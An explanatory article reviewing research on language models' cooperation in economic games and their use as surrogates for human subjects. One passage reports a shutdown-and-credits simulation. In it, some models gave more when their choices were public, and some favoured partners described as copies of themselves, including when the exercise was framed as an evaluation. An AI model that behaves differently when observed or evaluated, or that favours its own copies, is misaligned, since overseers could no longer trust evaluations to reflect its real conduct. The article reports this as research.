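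The gap between 71.5% and GPT-4's 91.7% doesn't show that chatbots have become less cooperative, because GPT-4's figure is for the first round only. Affonso's rates cover whole games, typically ten rounds, against opponents that included constant defectors. A player who starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move will cooperate in all ten rounds with a constant cooperator, but only in the first with a constant defector. Claude Opus 4.6 played almost this way, cooperating 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99% to 100% of the time, more than GPT-4 had.

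The opponents also varied between models. The cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while the most capable models played only fixed strategies, with a single trial for each pairing. This makes small differences in the ranking unreliable, but it cannot explain why GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first.

The last round reveals more about motives because cooperating can no longer bring later rewards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in none of the tenth, which is consistent with cooperating only for later gain. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but adds that they may just not be applying the logic of a final round. De Melo and colleagues found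 a similar split when the partner was generous, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperating in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defecting.

Results for the same model can still differ widely between experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but its cooperation rate did not exceed 18.5% in any round of Affonso's games. Until someone explains such gaps, it is risky to treat a cooperation rate from one experiment as a fixed trait of the model.

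### The newest models

Tests of models released since mid-2026 show the same variety. In one *OpenSocialJax* (2026) task, players can spend effort on cleaning, which lets apples grow for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate, while GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In a second task, where picking too many apples slows regrowth, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than a greedy player. Waiting for apples to regrow also raises a player's own harvest, so Claude's restraint may show foresight as much as kindness.

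The same ambiguity appears in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimated close to zero altruism for Muse and Qwen models from their choices in games. The models' partners earned little in a public goods game but did better in two other games, where protecting one's own payoff can also protect the partner's.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, designed an experiment to separate altruism from strategic generosity. They point out that giving up a reward for another player does not show altruism by itself, because the giver may expect a favor or a better reputation in return. In their simulation, models earned credits to pay their own running costs and faced shutdown if they ran out. The researchers varied who the other model was and whether future partners would learn of the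 decision, since strategic generosity should increase when it is public.

Publicity affected the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and, with some partners, those of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model. When its choices were private, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another model's credits as much weight as its own only if the prompt described that model as a copy of itself or as having similar goals. Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly every partner's credits the same weight as its own (*b* = 0.5), and publicity made little difference. It accepted its own shutdown to keep a partner running, though it more readily let a partner shut down if that partner spent spare credits on video games.

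Claude Fable's results come closest of all these to what an altruist would do, although the credits and shutdowns were fictional. Fable also became more selective and favored copies of itself when the prompt described the exercise as an evaluation in which success would be measured by the average number of credits a model earned. Perrault and Wilder warn that such dispositions are not very stable in current models, and that describing the task or the model's role differently can change their behavior dramatically.

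## Whether chatbots can stand in for human subjects

A human surrogate is a language model that researchers use in place of human participants. They describe an experiment or survey to the model, collect its answers repeatedly, and use them to predict what people would do. A chatbot's generosity matters little for this purpose unless it is generous in the same cases, and to the same degree, as the people it replaces.

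### The case for surrogates

The idea of using chatbots in place of human subjects predates the PNAS study. In 2023 the economist John Horton called such simulated participants "homo silicus". Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe how Horton had GPT-3.5 repeat a 2002 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one player, the dictator, chooses between two fixed divisions. In one version, the dictator could take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. Horton told the model to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about its own payoff, and its choices followed the instruction. Older versions of GPT-3 had not followed such instructions. Researchers could now apparently create different kinds of participants by describing them to the model.

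The main attractions of simulated subjects are cost and scale. Jackson and colleagues, in a November 2026 draft of their paper on AI behavioral science, point out that researchers can simulate an interview in seconds for pennies, and can run millions of interactions under more conditions than they could try on people. Researchers can also simulate people who rarely take part in studies, such as political elites and small minorities. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that simulated respondents do not tire of long questionnaires. It also describes a more modest proposal, "simulate-then-validate", in which researchers use simulations only to decide which studies to run on people.

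Interest in using chatbots as research subjects had spread well beyond economics by 2024. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* reported on a review of more than a dozen studies that tested or proposed using language models to replace human subjects or analyze results.

The most ambitious surrogate is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote that Centaur can predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur predicted the behavior of human players better than that of artificial ones, as human observers had done in an earlier study. He took this as a sign that it had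 learned something important about human cognition. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, called it "pretty impressive".

### What the Turing test's authors proposed

Mei and colleagues tested chatbots with experiments designed for people because they wanted to know how AI systems behave before anyone entrusts them with decisions. They did not propose replacing human participants. The closest they came was a remark that studying when AI acts like a human could help explain why people have certain traits. They also wrote that the future would tell how far AI "enhances humans rather than substituting for them", but they were apparently referring to society, not research.

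Two later papers cite the study in ways that fit that aim. Jackson and colleagues cite it as a way to assess AI, and *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites it for its records of human players. But both papers share authors with the study, so they provide little evidence of how anyone else understood it.

GPT-4's answers are too uniform to replace those of a population, though the finding that it was "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" suggests that they could stand in for one person's.

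### The 11–20 game

Gao, Lee and colleagues tested the surrogate idea directly in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, published in PNAS in June 2025. They used the 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

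The safe request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which would pay 39 shekels. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and one who expects 18 should ask for 17, which pays 37 if the guess is right and 17 if it is wrong. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning, with a request of 20 as level 0. The typical choice among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, or level 3.

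The preprint, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), reports running the game 1,000 times on each of eight models between February and April 2024: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llama models. Most of the advanced models chose 20 or 19, but GPT-3.5's answers were spread over every level and varied more than people's. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one, and the larger models were not reliably closer to it.

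Gao and colleagues also ran two variants from the original experiment. In one, a request for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People responded by choosing 19 more often, GPT-3.5 moved toward 12, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. In the other variant, any request below 20 costs a fixed three shekels. People's choices hardly changed, so GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus matched their reaction, but probably only because the two models gave the same answer in every version.

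The team then tried most of the methods that others had recommended for making models more human-like.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding encouragement such as "take a deep breath" | Little effect on the largest models; some smaller ones changed without becoming more human-like |
| Giving models the demographic profiles of 143 American participants | No more variety and no closer match |
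| Showing three sample answers with reasons | Models largely copied the samples |
| Letting GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 consult the 2012 paper | Closer to people, but still significantly different |
| Using Centaur | Varied answers, but not in human proportions |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the human choices | No significant difference from people |

The success in the last row means little, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, because they compared GPT-4o with the same 108 choices it had been trained to imitate. They also noted that fine-tuning requires plenty of human data, even though surrogates would be most useful where such data are scarce.

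Some models failed because they misunderstood the rules, and both versions of Claude 3 sometimes explained their choices as if asking for one shekel *more* earned the bonus. Claude 3 Opus also cited fairness to the other player as a reason for high requests, which Gao and colleagues attributed to RLHF. Such explanations are weak evidence, however. GPT-4, for example, attributed its choice of 19 to loss aversion, but it chose no lower in the variant that fixed the possible loss.

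Failure in one simple game is enough to refute the claim that language models can generally replace people in experiments, but it cannot show how often they would fail. The models also date from early 2024, and the paper does not rule out that later ones do better.

Gao and colleagues did not present their results as a reply to the behavioral Turing test, and the January 2025 version of their preprint does not cite it. That version credits Horton and others with the idea of using chatbots as surrogates for human subjects. One of the team also traced the idea to four 2023 papers, by Horton and by researchers in political science, psychology and marketing, in a webinar for marketers, *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (Lee, 2026).

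The press coverage was blunter than the paper. Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* explained the game clearly but credited the one success to GPT-4 instead of a fine-tuned GPT-4o. It quoted the team's comparison of research that substitutes chatbots for human subjects to a psychologist "interviewing a parrot" to learn about its owner, and ended by telling social scientists they had been warned. It left out the team's evidence on memorization and the one use of chatbots they still recommended, generating ideas for hypotheses.

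### Changes of wording, language and role

Gao and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the rules the same. When they switched from English to Chinese, GPT-3.5 made more requests in the middle of the range, while GPT-4 moved to shallower reasoning. Assigning GPT-3.5 the role of a rational player or a human player narrowed its answers to levels of reasoning that are rare among people. A researcher who tries only one prompt could easily mistake one of these patterns for the model's usual behavior.

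Mei and colleagues had found the same kind of prompt sensitivity but counted it among the signs of "human-like complex behavior". GPT-3.5 gave away more in the dictator game when it was asked to explain its choice or when a game host was watching. As responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 usually accepted as little as $1 when told to play a mathematician and usually demanded $50 when told to play a legislator. It also demanded more, on average, when told the proposer's gender, whichever gender that was.

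People respond to framing too, so a model changing its choices when a prompt is reworded does not by itself count for or against using it as a surrogate. It is more useful to test whether the same rewording changes people's and models' choices in the same direction and by a similar amount. Mei and colleagues had little data on this. They called their framing and learning analyses "far from systematic" and suggested comparing models with people as a next step.

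Mei and his colleagues made one such comparison in the bomb risk game, although it concerned experience rather than wording. After a bomb wiped out its winnings, GPT-3.5 opened fewer boxes in the next round. People did the same, but to a lesser extent, while GPT-4 barely reacted and still mostly opened 50. Neither model's behavior would have predicted the size of the human response.

Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari found a more extreme case in an experiment that Phelps and Russell summarize. The experiment presented the same games as a meeting between chief executives, an environmental conference, a rivalry between colleagues or a chat between friends. GPT-3.5 was sensitive to all these settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate between friends and at the minimum rate everywhere else. Human cooperation also varies with the setting, but a whole population would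 hardly swing from one extreme to the other. The result also suggests that GPT-4's high cooperation rate in the Turing test was partly due to how the researchers described the game.

Researchers assign characters to models to restore some of the missing human variety. Horton's results were encouraging, but later results are mixed. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games between models playing greedy, fair or selfless characters. The models nearly always picked a strategy that suited their character, but the greedy and selfless ones didn't produce the splits the researchers expected of such people. The researchers based these expectations on earlier experiments, and expected a greedy proposer, for example, to keep at least 70%.

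A prompt can also change more than the experimenter intends. Jackson and colleagues cite work by George Gui and Olivier Toubia in which a language model, given a high price for a product, also responded as if competitors' prices were high. A simulated pricing experiment would then mix the effect of the product's own price with that of competitors' prices, which a researcher wants to separate. Jackson and colleagues now recommend publishing every behavioral result with a "sensitivity profile", a record of how much the result changes across many paraphrases and formats. The 2024 study falls well short of that, since it used one main wording for each game and a handful of variations.

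### Games the models may have read about

A model can also look human because of training-data contamination. If its training text includes a famous experiment and the published results, the model can repeat those results without working out a response.

Gao and colleagues picked the 11–20 game partly because it is less well known than the beauty contest, an older test of the same kind of reasoning. In the beauty contest, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Other researchers had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in that game. Gao's team asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of both games. Accuracy was 75% to 100% for the beauty contest and near zero for the 11–20 game, where only Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded, 2.9% of the time. The team concluded that human-like play in classic games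 may come from memory.

The recall test makes that explanation plausible, but a model can recall a game's rules without having learned how people play it. The link to the behavioral Turing test is also indirect, because the beauty contest was not among its six games and Gao and colleagues did not test recall of those six. The models could probably have recalled most of them, since they are old and widely taught. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be familiar with classic experiments and the answers people expect.

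Even so, recall of human results cannot explain the chatbots' widely reported choices. A model that copied the published averages would have given away much less than $50 as dictator and cooperated far less often than GPT-4 did. If contamination played a part, GPT-4 may have learned more from what economists write about fair splits than from what their subjects chose.

How much contamination matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. A company that wants to know how its chatbot divides money when a user asks can largely ignore it, because the user gets the same answer whether or not it came from a textbook. Contamination matters more if the chatbot will handle negotiations that look nothing like a textbook game. It is a serious problem for the claim that a model reasons like a person, and just as serious for using a model in place of human subjects in a new experiment, where there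 are no published results to reproduce.

The 11–20 game will not stay obscure, and Gao and colleagues warned that their findings could change once a model memorized the game or their paper.

### Surrogates since 2025

Some of the best evidence for surrogates comes from predicting the results of whole experiments. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments. Steve Bickley of the Australian university QUT said they do so "surprisingly well". According to Jackson and colleagues, the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large, and the correlations were weaker for mega-studies, in which many research groups test interventions together. Because the predicted effects are too large, they are more useful for ranking possible experiments than for estimating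 effect sizes.

Centaur has attracted two kinds of criticism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the step from reproducing human behavior to sharing the mechanisms of human thought. That step matters for a theory of the mind, but a surrogate only needs to predict correctly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported a criticism more damaging to Centaur's use as a surrogate. It described newer research suggesting that Centaur was mostly good at memorizing patterns, in which case its predictions may fail on unfamiliar tasks. The Centaur team had not answered the magazine's questions when the article appeared.

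Mei's group has meanwhile moved from testing chatbots to modeling people. In *Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025), the four researchers who ran the Turing test and nine colleagues introduced their own models of human behavior, made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on behavioral data. Jackson and colleagues report that Be.FM reproduces the distributions of choices in the games it was trained on and generalizes to new data on personality and demographics.

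*BehaviorBench*, from the same group, then compared 20 models on 12 tasks, using data that included records from MobLab's games and the personality questionnaire. It scored the models separately on how well they predicted individuals and how well they matched the distribution of a population.

| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on distributions | Spread of answers, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
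| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 63% |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 93% |

The leading general models still vary too little in their responses, even when asked to imitate people rather than give their own answers. Centaur comes much closer to human variety but is poor at predicting what a particular person will do. Its rank of 18 somewhat exaggerates this weakness, because the individual ranking includes an economics contest and other tests of knowledge. But Centaur also trailed the leading models on survey answers.

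No model predicted individuals very accurately. Given a player's earlier rounds, the best model's prediction of the next move was off by an average of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Given all but one of a person's answers to the personality questionnaire, the best model predicted the missing answer correctly 49% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 649,394 examples of behavioral data. The models' match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions about individuals improved by 4% to 12.3%. This shows that training on human choices can recover much of the variety that chatbots lose. The training and test sets did not overlap, but they came from the same sources, so the gains do not show that the models would work in an unfamiliar experiment, and Centaur's failure in the 11–20 game is a reason to doubt that they would.

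Jackson and colleagues point out that the shortage of data on the groups that are hardest to recruit makes simulating them attractive, but also makes it hard to tell whether a simulation is right. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues accept that surrogates have ethical advantages in studies that could harm participants, but warn that models can systematically misrepresent some groups, which wrongs those groups and produces bad science.

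Jackson and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat simulated results for such groups as hypotheses and test them on whatever human samples they can find. Their position is close to that of Gao and colleagues, and the two groups now disagree mainly about piloting. Jackson and colleagues see a role for simulations in planning experiments if researchers check the simulations against human results. Gao and colleagues would use models only to generate ideas, and caution that synthetic data can mislead even in preliminary work. A follow-up human study only partly addresses that concern. It will expose an effect that exists only in the simulation, but if the simulation misses a real effect, researchers may never run the study that would have found it.
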